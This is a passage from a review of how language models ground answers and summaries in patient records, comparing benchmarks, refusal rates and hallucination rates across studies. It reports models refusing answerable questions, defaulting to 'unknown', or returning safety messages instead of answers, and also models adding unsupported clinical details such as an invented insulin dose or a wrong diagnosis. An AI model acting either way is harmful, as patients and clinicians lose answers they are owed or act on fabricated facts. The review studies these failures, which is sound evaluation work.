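| Professionalism | 3.43 | 2.93–3.53 |
| Total out of 20 | 14.49 | 12.14–14.27 |

Every model scored higher than the physicians for correct information in questions but lower for including enough key information. The physicians had the highest total score for answers, with ByteDance's Doubao close behind.

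None of these scores measures grounding. "Factual consistency" meant that an answer agreed with medical facts and addressed the question, and "evidence for statements" meant that it contained support for its conclusions. An answer could therefore score well on both while describing a treatment the patient never had.

The reviewers also disagreed a good deal about the answers. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when reviewers give the same items similar scores and close to 0 when their scores have little in common. It was 0.810 for questions and 0.328 for answers. Those figures are for the reliability of the three reviewers' average score. For a single reviewer, the values were 0.596 and 0.141, so one physician's score for an answer was a poor guide to another's. According to the researchers, reviewers agreed more on questions because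 they could compare them with the patient's report, whereas complex cases in older patients have no single correct answer. Because agreement on the answers was so low, the small gap between the physicians and Doubao means little.

#### A question that assumes a diagnosis

Hunyuan generated one question about treatment although the information provided did not establish a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues write that the question should have been about which tests to do next, and they call the error a typical case of hallucination. Like "Did my smoking cause this?", the question contains an assumption that the record does not support. An answer may then be medically sound for the assumed disease but ungrounded for that patient, and checking only the answer could miss the problem.

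### What expert reviewers removed or changed

Medical experts reviewed every question-answer pair in three other question sets before release. Their corrections suggest how often the models' answers were wrong, but the experts also made changes for reasons unrelated to grounding.

#### MeDiSumQA

Some MIMIC-IV discharge summaries end with a letter to the patient in everyday language. *MeDiSumQA* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2025) used these letters to create questions a patient might ask. Llama 3 70B divided each letter into sentences, and a program confirmed that the sentences matched the original word for word. Llama 3 then wrote questions and answers and cited the sentence each answer came from. The researchers also checked these references.

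They then removed the letter from the summary. A model taking the test has to answer from the rest of the document, which may not contain everything that was in the letter.

A single physician reviewed the 500 pairs, according to Dada and colleagues, and kept 416. There were five reasons for rejecting a pair:

- The answer did not fit the question. One question asked which medicine to avoid because of a possible allergy, and the answer was "You were prescribed ibuprofen."
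- The answer was incomplete, such as one that named vancomycin but left out the patient's other antibiotics.
- The answer was unsafe. An instruction to take 3 mg of Coumadin, a blood thinner, did not mention the blood tests that it requires.
- The answer was only in the letter.
- The question was too easy or contained its own answer.

Only the rule about the letter directly concerns grounding. The ibuprofen answer may well have been an accurate statement from the letter, in which case citing its source sentence would not have revealed the error. Dada and colleagues do not say how many of the 84 rejected pairs broke each rule, so the 16.8% rejection rate cannot be used as a rate of ungrounded answers.

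#### EHRNoteQA

Kweon and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions, each about a different patient with one to three discharge summaries. The prompt required the answer to be in the summaries. They used a second prompt to generate a correct answer and four incorrect ones for each question, to make a multiple-choice test. Three clinicians reviewed the question-answer pairs, with one clinician per pair.

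The clinicians removed 38 questions because they were clinically unimportant or not something a doctor would ask. Neither reason concerns whether the record contains the answer. The clinicians changed 206 of the remaining 962 questions, mostly to make them clearer or less detailed. They also changed 338 of the answers (35%), some because the question had changed and others because the answer was inaccurate or incomplete.

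Only 206 questions changed, so at least 132 answers must have changed while their questions stayed the same. Even these answers were not all wrong originally. In one published example, GPT-4 listed the treatments given to a patient whose bowel had stopped moving after surgery: nothing by mouth, fluids through a drip and medicines to restart the bowel. The clinician replaced the list with "supportive care", though the example contains no sign that the original, more detailed answer was ungrounded.

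Other examples do involve errors of fact. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had surgery on a fractured right tibia and a fractured left fibula, two bones of the lower leg, and the corrected answer added the left tibia. In another example, GPT-4 gave a patient's discharge diagnosis after his second admission as a seizure disorder and the abuse of several drugs, and the clinician changed it to constipation. Kweon and colleagues do not say where GPT-4 found the original diagnoses. These diagnoses could have come from the earlier admission or from a list of past illnesses, in which case they were in the source text but did not answer the question.

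#### EHRNote-ChatQA

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, June 2026) presented a larger set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a series of connected questions about each of 1,000 patients, who each had one to five discharge summaries. Each question about a patient's care was followed by a source question, which asked which sections of which summaries supported the answer. All the questions were multiple choice, and the correct choice for a source question had to name the smallest set of sections that was enough to support the answer.

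Eleven physicians and a nurse reviewed the questions. They removed the whole series for 33 patients, either because the questions were unnatural and could not be fixed or because faulty de-identification had damaged the section headings that the source questions relied on. Among the 8,036 questions about care that remained, they made these changes:

| What the reviewers revised | Number | Share | Reason |
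|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about care | 125 | 1.6% | Not what an expert would naturally ask |
| Correct answers about care | 101 | 1.3% | Partly or wholly incorrect according to the summaries |
| Correct answers about sources | 425 | 5.3% | Partly or wholly incorrect sections |

The 1.3% is the closest of these figures to a rate of ungrounded answers, although it may also include contradictions and incomplete answers. The reviewers changed source answers about four times as often, so Gemini could give a correct answer but the wrong source. Some source answers may have failed only because they named one extra section.

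The 1.3% may be too low, because each series had only one reviewer and nobody measured how many errors the reviewers missed. The twelve EHRNote-ChatQA reviewers covered 16,072 pairs in three weeks, or about 1,340 each, while each EHRNoteQA clinician reviewed 50 pairs every ten days. Some of this difference may be because the EHRNote-ChatQA reviewers could read a patient's summaries once and then check about 16 questions on them. Still, the difference in pace and the style changes in EHRNoteQA make it unsafe to conclude from 35% and 1.3% that Gemini was many times more accurate than GPT-4.

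### Answers drawn from hundreds of notes

A record with hundreds of notes gives a model many more chances to miss a fact or take one from the wrong hospital stay. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 675 question-answer pairs about 68 patients at Stanford, who had a median of 400 notes each. A model first extracted facts from the notes written before an admission and removed duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the admission report to select questions a doctor would want answered, but its answers could use only the extracted facts.

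Two physicians independently reviewed each pair. They judged 97.8% of the questions and 92.0% of the answers consistent with the patient's chart, and 89.8% of the answers complete. The models' answers also scored lower than their questions in the exam study. Here, 8.0% of answers were inconsistent with the chart, compared with 5.5% marked wrong in EHR-DS-QA, although Gemini is a much newer model than Llama 2. The source text could explain the difference, since each EHR-DS-QA answer came from a single discharge summary.

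The physicians also checked the facts that Gemini had listed in support of each answer, and found that they supported it in 88.0% of pairs. In at least 4% of pairs, therefore, the answer must have been consistent with the chart but not supported by its list. A reader who checked such an answer against its list could wrongly conclude that Gemini had invented something.

Cahoon and colleagues kept 508 of the 675 pairs, those that were clinically relevant and in which at least one of two reviewers found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant. Some pairs were removed because their questions were not clinically relevant (the physicians judged only 83.7% of the questions relevant), so the 167 removals are not a count of ungrounded answers. The remaining pairs may also contain errors, since a pair was kept even if one reviewer objected to the answer, as long as the other found no fault.

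Incomplete reference answers can also make facts from the record look invented when researchers use them to grade models. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models on the 508 questions and measured how many of the facts in each reply were also in the reference answer. The average share ranged from 17% to 63%, depending on the model and how it searched the record. The researchers also checked the replies to 50 randomly chosen questions against the patients' records and found that 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the record. Most of the facts that were missing from Gemini's reference answers were therefore in the patients' records.

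## What models do when the record is silent

Questions often come from a person or a fixed form before anyone knows whether the record contains the answer. A patient may ask why doctors chose an operation over medicine, or a registry form may require the patient's arrival time at the hospital. The model must answer from the source text or say that the text does not contain the answer.

### Four outcomes

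Each reply is a grounded answer, an ungrounded answer, a correct refusal or a false refusal. The letters in the table stand for the number of replies of each kind.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| The source text contains the answer | Grounded answer (G), or a wrong or ungrounded one (W) | False refusal (F) |
| The source text does not contain the answer | Ungrounded answer (U) | Correct refusal (C) |

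Two rates follow from these counts:

- Ungrounded answers among unanswerable questions = U / (U + C)
- False refusals among answerable questions = F / (G + W + F)

Overall accuracy is (G + C) divided by the number of questions, and it can hide both rates. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the record answers 80 of them. One model gets those 80 right and invents answers to the other 20. A more cautious model declines all 20 unanswerable questions but also declines 20 answerable ones, and gets the other 60 right. Both models have an overall accuracy of 80%.

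| | Model that always answers | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Ungrounded answers among unanswerable questions | 100% | 0% |
| False refusals among answerable questions | 0% | 25% |

Accuracy also depends on the share of questions that the record can answer. If the record contained answers to only 60 of the 100 questions and the models behaved the same way, the first would score 60% and the second 85%. If it contained answers to all 100, the first would score 100% and the second 75%, so a test without unanswerable questions favors the model that invents answers.

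A model could get full marks on a test with only unanswerable questions by declining everything. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 general question sets, avoids this by pairing unanswerable questions with answerable ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from it, of which 44.7% were unanswerable.

### "No" and "not documented"

An ungrounded answer on a form can be as short as "no", which is what the medical student answered after finding no mention of a CPAP machine in the record.

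Some forms therefore add a "not documented" option to "yes" and "no". *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model fill in items about discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not_documented". The model may answer "no" only if the note contains explicit negative evidence, such as "patient denies alcohol use". A statement that there is no family history of cognitive impairment does not count, because it concerns the family and not the patient. The prompt also includes a warning that most notes will leave many items undocumented.

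A model that is allowed to answer "unknown" may do so even when the record contains the answer. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (2026) tested an openly available model on filling in a 134-item form from the notes of an Italian emergency department, and found that the model had a cautious bias towards "unknown".

### Patients' questions in ArchEHR-QA

ArchEHR-QA is a competition in which research teams build systems that answer patients' questions from hospital notes and cite the sentences they relied on. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) describe making the first 134 cases from posts on a public health forum by people who had recently been in hospital or had a relative there. For each post, they searched MIMIC for similar discharge summaries and selected by hand those that could help answer the question. They then changed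 details in the post to match the note, such as "mother" to "father".

Each case also has a short version of the question as a clinician would put it and an excerpt from the note with numbered sentences. Annotators labelled every sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Excerpts averaged about 26 sentences, between six and seven of them essential. Clinicians wrote a reference answer of about 75 words for each case.

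#### How the citations are scored

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) includes a case about a blocked bile duct. The patient asked whether medicine could have flushed out the sludge or whether the only cure was ERCP, a procedure in which doctors reach the bile duct with a tube passed through the mouth. In the eight-sentence note excerpt, sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, 2 and 8 are supplementary, and 3 and 4 are not relevant.

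A sample answer from a system cited sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8. The strict score counts only essential sentences as correct:

- Precision, the share of cited sentences that are essential, is 2/4 = 50%.
- Recall, the share of essential sentences that the answer cites, is 2/4 = 50%.
- F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is also 50%.

The lenient score counts supplementary sentences as well. Precision is then 3/4, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 60%.

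The organisers call this score "factuality", but it measures which sentences an answer cites, not whether they support its claims. The sample answer cites sentence 1 for the claim that medication alone might not clear the blockage. Sentence 1 describes a stent that doctors placed to drain the duct and does not mention medication, but the citation earns full credit because the sentence is essential. An answer could therefore get a perfect F1 and still contain ungrounded statements.

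A second score, for relevance, compares the answer's wording and meaning with a reference text. The clinicians' reference answers are not fully grounded either. In the case of a man with a ruptured aorta, the clinician added from general medical knowledge, without citing a sentence, that such a rupture needs immediate repair "or the patient will die".

#### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition of ArchEHR-QA drew 29 teams. The organisers scored the systems first with preliminary sentence labels and again after settling disagreements between annotators. For 2026 they split the task into four parts with separate rankings. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026) list the leading results in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*.

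| Edition and part | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, preliminary labels | Strict citation F1 | 60.5 |
| 2025, preliminary labels | Average of citation F1 and relevance | 53.7 |
| 2025, final labels | Strict citation F1 | 58.8 |
| 2025, final labels | Average of citation F1 and relevance | 46.9 |
| 2026, rewriting the patient's question | Similarity to the clinician's version | 31.2 |
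| 2026, finding the evidence | Strict F1 | 63.7 |
| 2026, writing the answer | Similarity to the clinician's answer | 36.3 |
| 2026, linking a finished answer to the note | F1 | 81.5 |

Under the final 2025 labels, the winning system found 72.0% of the essential sentences, but only 49.6% of its citations were to essential sentences, and about 27% were to sentences with no relevance to the question. The organisers' baseline, a plain prompt to Llama 3.3, was more selective, with 65.3% of its citations to essential sentences, but it found only 32.8% of the essential sentences.

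The 2025 rankings depended heavily on the reference text. The organisers compared answers with the questions and note excerpts in the preliminary scoring, but with the clinicians' answers in the final scoring. DMIS Lab, which had been first, dropped to 19th place, and its relevance score fell from 48.8 to 15.4.

The rise from 58.8 to 63.7 is weak evidence of progress between the two years, because in 2026 teams selected the evidence as a separate task and worked on 47 new cases. The new notes averaged 497 words, compared with 380 for the 2025 test (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026, *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*).

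Majeedi and colleagues reached 63.7 with GPT-4.1. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had the models draft answers before choosing evidence, and scored 62.9. The labels may limit the scores. When clinicians first reviewed the sentence labels for the original cases, they agreed with 77.1% of them, and a second reviewer agreed with 84.7% of the clinicians' labels. Most changes in the second review were from essential to supplementary, and the strict score depends on that distinction.

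Systems did much better at linking a clinician's finished answer to the note, where they only had to find the sentences that supported each statement. Deciding which sentences are needed to answer a question is harder, and people disagree about it too.

None of these scores measures refusal. Soni and Demner-Fushman selected notes that could help answer each question, so the cases were not designed to include any that a model should refuse to answer. Arvan and colleagues found that in eight cases with sensitive clinical content, the model returned a safety message instead of an answer. These are not false refusals as defined here, because the message made no claim about the record, but the patient would still have had no answer.

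### Registry forms for heart patients

Hospitals in the United States report heart procedures to national registries. Trained staff called abstractors read each patient's record and fill in a form with hundreds of questions. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same questions from real records at two medical centres. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, for the simpler ones. They instructed the models to answer when confident and decline when not.

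The main test covered 4,214 question-patient pairs, drawn from 232 questions and 25 patients. Two abstractors answered each question independently, agreed about 98% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. For each question, the model received only the types of document where experienced abstractors expected to find the answer.

The models answered 4,171 times and declined 43 times (1%). Of all the replies, 87% matched the abstractors' answer exactly, 2% matched it partly and 9% did not match, so wrong answers were about nine times as common as refusals.

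| Type of question | Accuracy | Share declined |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines given and events that occurred | 96.1% | 0.2% |
| Times of events | 62.0% | 4.9% |

The models declined more often on the harder type of question, but not nearly often enough to avoid the errors. The figures for times come from only four questions, each asked about at least 20 patients. Accuracy was 20% for the time of arrival at the hospital. The lowest accuracy was 12%, for the reason a patient had come to the catheterisation laboratory, where doctors examine and treat the heart's arteries.

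A wrong answer here can still come from the record. The ambulance handover, the triage note and the bill can give different arrival times, so a model may copy a recorded time that is not the one needed for the registry. Matheson and colleagues do not separate such mistakes from invented values.

They also do not report how many of the 4,214 pairs had no answer in the documents, so neither rate from the four-outcome table can be calculated. Their "answerable rate" counts sources rather than questions. In a pilot with three patients, the model listed every source that might answer a question and judged whether each one did. The average share of usable sources ranged from 40.3% for questions about the hospital stay to 79.0% for laboratory results. Questions about a patient's history had an average of 89 possible sources, of which 42.2% were usable. A question needs only one usable source, so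 every question could have an answer even at these rates.

Matheson and colleagues think the models guessed because training usually rewards a correct answer but does not reward a response of "I don't know". Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, which conducted the study, and the other two advise the company.

### Correct answers that go beyond the record

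A model can also answer correctly without finding the answer in the record. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, first released in October 2025, tested four open Qwen2.5 models on questions about patients with long histories. The models received all of a patient's notes in one condition and none in another.

The multiple-choice questions came from EHRNoteQA, where random guessing would score 20%. The two larger models scored 91.0% and 89.3% with all the notes, and 58.3% and 59.2% without any. The researchers attribute the scores without notes to memorisation, but some of the correct options may have been the most plausible ones. The questions had no option to decline, so the result does not show whether the models would have refused if they could.

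When the models wrote their own answers, some got the main point right but added unsupported details. One gave the correct reason for a patient's visit but added a symptom, and another added a recommendation. An LLM judge scored each answer separately for correctness and faithfulness. Its instructions for correctness did not penalise additions compatible with the reference answer, so if the reference said that a patient went to hospital, "went to hospital on Tuesday" would get full marks.

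The researchers describe this pattern among answers on which their measures disagreed, but they do not count how often it happened. Their faithfulness score would not give a reliable rate, because the judge was given the reference answer but not the patient's notes. As with the Stanford questions, facts that were in the notes but missing from the reference answer could look invented. The judge could also accept a statement because it agreed with established medical knowledge, even if it was not in the record.

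The study provides little evidence about refusals. The researchers removed the unanswerable pairs from RadQA before testing. Of the 185 EHRNoteQA questions with long records that they sorted by type, only four required a model to recognise missing or negative information.

#### An actor with an incomplete script

Whether added information counts as an error depends on the answer's purpose. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play patients in five written teaching cases. Four trainee anaesthetists questioned it about symptoms, examinations and test results, and two reviewers compared its 547 answers with the scripts.

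In 79 answers (14.4%), GPT-4o supplied information that was not in the script. The invented details included a 20-year smoking history and a nightly dose of 30 units of long-acting insulin. Trewren and colleagues had encouraged such details to make the conversation realistic, and the reviewers found all 79 answers medically reasonable. The researchers therefore report a hallucination rate of 0%. All 79 answers were ungrounded under this report's definition, and the researchers warn that an invented insulin dose could lead to a wrong prescription in real care.

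GPT-4o, playing a patient, said he had no dental caps or crowns. The examination section of the script described a crown, but GPT-4o did not have that section when it answered questions about the patient's history. The reviewers accepted the answer because real patients forget dental work. But a system reading only part of a real record could also give a confident "no" that another document contradicts.

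GPT-4o also wrongly declined to answer four questions that the script did answer, including one about a patient's height and weight. At most 468 of the questions had an answer in the script, so the false refusal rate was at least 0.9%. The rate of ungrounded answers among unanswerable questions can't be calculated, because Trewren and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o correctly declined.

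### Unanswerable questions in medical exams

Tests of general medical knowledge measure refusal more clearly, although they do not involve reading a patient's record. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that common medical tests such as MedQA contain only questions that have an answer. MetaMedQA, a modified version of MedQA, has 1,373 questions, and for 162 of them the correct option is "I don't know or cannot answer". Some of these are badly formed, and 100 are about an organ that does not exist.

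In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested Jev and GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026). Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, assigns a probability to each option rather than writing text, and GPT-6 Sol is a language model from OpenAI. Jev chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 10.5% of the 162 questions and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. Of the remaining 145 questions, Jev picked a specific medical answer for 104 and "None of the above" for 41. Choosing "None of the above" for a question about a fictional organ at least partly rejects the question, so the 10.5% may understate how often Jev detected a problem.

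GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly but missed more than nine in ten of the unanswerable ones. Its overall accuracy was still 82.7%, because unanswerable questions made up only 12% of the test. Jev chose "I don't know or cannot answer" 18 times, and 17 of those choices were correct.

Neither model was warned that some questions might have no answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite earlier results in which GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with a plain prompt and between 44.4% and 51.8% with prompts that included a warning. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports higher figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on altered MedQA questions. One option, explained in the prompt, meant that the correct answer was missing or the information was insufficient. Opus 4.8 chose it for 82 of 100 questions when the correct answer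 was removed and for 80 of 100 when the necessary context was removed. It chose a specific answer for the rest.

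## Statements in summaries that the source does not contain

A request for a summary contains no specific question, so the model has no obvious point at which to say that information is missing from the record. If the record lacks something that summaries usually include, such as a follow-up appointment, the model can leave it out or write something plausible. Two studies from 2025 found unsupported statements in 42% of summaries and 1.47% of sentences, respectively. Most of the gap between these figures comes from the difference in units.

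### Summaries of emergency visits

The 42% comes from Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had two OpenAI models summarise 100 randomly chosen visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. All the patients were adults who were discharged without being admitted to the hospital. Each summary was based on one clinician's note. The notes had a median length of about 800 words, and GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235. The prompt included the instruction "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." Both models date from June 2023 and are many generations old.

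Two trainee emergency doctors independently compared each summary with the note. They called a statement a hallucination only if the note did not contain the correct information, and an inaccuracy if the note contained it but the summary got it wrong. These categories correspond roughly to unsupported statements and contradictions, respectively.

| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
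|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | 42% | 64% |
| Contradiction | 10% | 36% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

In their comments, the reviewers described 48 unsupported statements in GPT-4's summaries. In 15 of these, GPT-4 had filled a gap left by de-identification software, for example by writing "headache" where the software had removed a word from the note. A hospital's own notes would not have these gaps. Without them, between 27% and 33% of the summaries would still have contained an unsupported statement, because removing the 15 statements could clear at most 15 summaries, and the other 33 statements could be in at most 33 summaries.

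A senior emergency physician rated the potential harm of each of GPT-4's errors from 0 to 7. Unsupported statements averaged 0.42, less than omissions (0.67) and contradictions (0.70). The average is low partly because many of the statements were standard advice that suited the patient. However, one statement scored 6. In it, GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. Ratings of this kind are rare. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

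### Notes written from consultations

The 1.47% comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues. Their source texts were transcripts from PriMock, a public set of acted primary care consultations. They tried 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 transcripts each, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. The article appeared in May 2025, so its results are at least a year and a half old.

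Two of the 50 doctors in the review checked each note against its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found 191 sentences that the transcripts did not support and rated 84 of them (44%) as major, meaning that the sentence could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

The reviewers classified 82 of the 191 as fabrications and 56 as errors of negation, which would include recording a symptom as absent when the patient has it. The 1.47% therefore appears to include some contradictions, which Williams and colleagues counted separately.

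Omissions were more common than unsupported sentences. The notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, or 3.45% of what the doctors and patients said. Of these omissions, 286 (17%) were major, more than three times the number of major unsupported sentences.

### From a rate per sentence to a rate per document

Suppose that every sentence in a note has the same probability *p* of being unsupported, whatever the other sentences contain. A single sentence is then supported with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* sentences are supported with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that the note has at least one unsupported sentence is

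1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1.47% and *n* = 30, this is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. At the same rate per sentence, it would be about 14% for a 10-sentence note and 59% for a 60-sentence note.

The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged 29 sentences, and the formula gives 35% for that length. This is close to the 42% reported for emergency summaries, so the two published rates may reflect similar performance.

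The emergency summaries were probably shorter, though. If 235 words make about 15 sentences, a rate of 42% per summary corresponds to 3.6% per sentence. Without the statements that filled de-identification gaps, the rate would be between 2.1% and 2.6%. In that range, the rate for GPT-4's summaries is still higher than the rate for the consultation notes, but less than twice as high. The published figures differ by a factor of nearly 30.

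The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often are not. A model that lists a patient's old prescription as current may repeat the error in the history, the medication list and the plan. When errors cluster, fewer documents contain them. The 191 unsupported sentences could be spread over 191 of the 450 notes (42%), or they could completely fill seven notes (less than 2%).

Some of the clustering is visible in the published results. In one of the 18 set-ups, the model first reduced the transcript to a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes from this set-up contained 54 of the 191 errors. Applying the formula separately to this set-up and to the other 17 gives estimates of about 89% of the 25 notes and 28% of the other 425 containing at least one error. This lowers the overall estimate from 35% to 31% of notes. Any further clustering within individual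 notes would lower it again.

Unsupported statements hardly cluster in the emergency summaries. If 48 statements were spread at random across 100 summaries, about 38 summaries would contain at least one, and the reviewers found 42 that did. The reviewers recorded errors by section, so they may have counted several related statements as one error, which would make the errors look more evenly spread than they were.

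### Doctors as a baseline

Judging by the letters that Hegselmann and colleagues annotated, models seem more reliable than doctors. The same two annotators found an average of 2.86 unsupported passages in the doctors' letters and 1.14 in 100 letters written by models. Xiao and colleagues report that unsupported passages make up 2.05% of the tokens in the models' letters, less than a third of the doctors' share.

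The comparison is unfair to the doctors, who had more information than was in the Brief Hospital Course, the annotators' source text. One doctor's letter includes an instruction to continue the home doses of metoprolol (for the heart) and simvastatin (for cholesterol), and the annotators marked a medication in it as unsupported. The doctor could have taken the instruction from the patient's medication list, but a model given only the hospital course would have had to guess it.

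The 2.86 is therefore not an error rate for doctors. Hegselmann and colleagues write that the restricted source probably led them to overestimate hallucinations in the doctors' letters. They used a single section to limit the annotators' work, which still took 12 to 18 minutes per letter. They released a version of the data with all the earlier sections of each discharge summary, but the annotators did not search those sections for the missing facts, so nobody knows how many of the 286 passages the rest of the record would support.

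The models' average of 1.14 is also hard to interpret, because it combines five set-ups that wrote letters about the same 20 hospital stays. Llama 2 averaged 2.60 unsupported passages when trained on unedited doctors' letters, and 1.55 when trained on the same letters with their unsupported passages removed. Three set-ups with GPT-4 averaged between 0.40 and 0.70. GPT-4's letters were longer than Llama 2's and left out about one key fact each, compared with almost four for Llama 2, so writing less does not explain its lower averages.

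A fairer comparison checks the model's and the doctor's summaries against everything the model read, without telling the reviewers who wrote which. Researchers in San Francisco did this in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), using 100 hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each stay from all the notes that preceded the discharge summary. Hospital physicians then checked its summary and the original doctor's against those notes.

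| Average number per account | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The difference in unsupported statements is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo made more errors overall because it left out more and got more of the recorded facts wrong. The physicians' 0.31 is about a ninth of the 2.86 in the annotated letters. The two studies used different documents and reviewers, but the much fuller source text probably explains much of the difference. Even 0.31 may overstate the error rate, since a doctor could have added something true that was not in the notes.

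NYU Langone Health in New York tested a model-based summary tool built into its record system on 100 admissions. Senior physicians there also flagged more inaccuracies in the tool's drafts than in those by physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Trainee doctors had nevertheless edited a smaller share of the tool's text, perhaps because they found less to correct in its style or because they trusted polished writing too much.

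Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that the average consultation note written by a person contains at least one error and four omissions. The generated notes in their study averaged 0.42 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions. This comparison is loose because the estimates for people come from other research with its own definition of an error.

### Tools in use at hospitals

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 visit notes. They rated 356 of the drafts and reported hallucinations in 41 (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%), according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026).

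The 11.5% has a narrower meaning than the rates from San Francisco because the survey defined a hallucination as information that was both inaccurate and not discussed during the visit. If a draft mentioned a patient's real high blood pressure that nobody had brought up, the physician had no reason to report it, but Williams and colleagues would have counted it. Physicians may also have overlooked some errors. They rated notes of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, without systematically comparing the drafts with recordings, and took a median of 38 seconds to enter the ratings. Fox and colleagues avoided this reliance on memory in their audit of three commercial scribes by comparing the notes with transcripts.

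The physicians rated the severity of each error from 0 to 5. Nine of the 41 hallucinations scored 4 or 5, meaning a potentially serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected the draft. Errors of all types with these scores included a false record that a patient had diabetes in one draft and an added instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain in another.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unchanged. Taylor does not report whether any of the unedited notes contained errors, and some may have needed no changes.

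Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, evaluated a tool in its record system that summarises inpatients' notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues that describes the results. An automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. On average, each summary had about 60 units, seven of them flagged. If the flags were independent, nearly every summary would have at least one.

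The evidence does not fully support Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts (11.79%). The researchers had tested the detector against physicians on only five summaries, where it agreed with them on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. If all nine were false alarms and the detector did equally well elsewhere, about 3 percentage points of the 11.79% would be false alarms. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector performs on unusual cases.

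The result also depends on which notes the detector searched. The tool used an average of 5.8% of a patient's available notes, and the other notes could support a statement that those do not. Yesil Science does not specify whether the detector searched the whole record.

When the tool produced a second summary, it had the same meaning as the first in 37.9% of 385 pairs. A clinician who has checked one version can't assume that the next contains the same statements.

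### Specialist reports and rewritten notes

Hospitals can use small open models to keep patient data on their own computers. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, tested such models on German reports of thrombectomies. A thrombectomy treats a stroke by removing a clot from an artery through a catheter. The researchers trained the models on 1,900 reports, then had them write the short closing impression for 100 others from the findings alone.

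A trainee radiologist compared the four best models' summaries with the findings and consulted an experienced neuroradiologist about any mismatches. Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. The models date from 2024 and have seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to save memory, so the results are weak evidence about larger models.

Nearly 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the artery that the doctors had reopened, and another 31% named the wrong artery or segment. Most of these errors count as contradictions in this report, because the findings normally contain the correct side and artery. Williams and colleagues would have classed them as inaccuracies (10% for GPT-4) rather than unsupported statements (42%).

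The 23% to 25% figure also leaves out many wrong statements. In 56 of its summaries, one model, Gemma 2, stated how many times the doctors had passed the catheter through the clot. The findings did not always include this number, so the model sometimes had to work it out from the description. The reviewers judged the number completely correct in only 23 of the 56 summaries, but they classified hardly any of the other 33 as hallucinations. If all 33 were counted, at least a third of Gemma 2's summaries would contain a hallucination, up from 23%.

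The prompt may have encouraged ungrounded statements. It included an instruction to pay particular attention to the TICI score, which grades how well blood flow has returned, but the findings in 17 of the 100 test reports had no such score. For those reports, the instruction was like an unanswerable question. Eminovic and colleagues left those reports out when they calculated how often the models got the score right.

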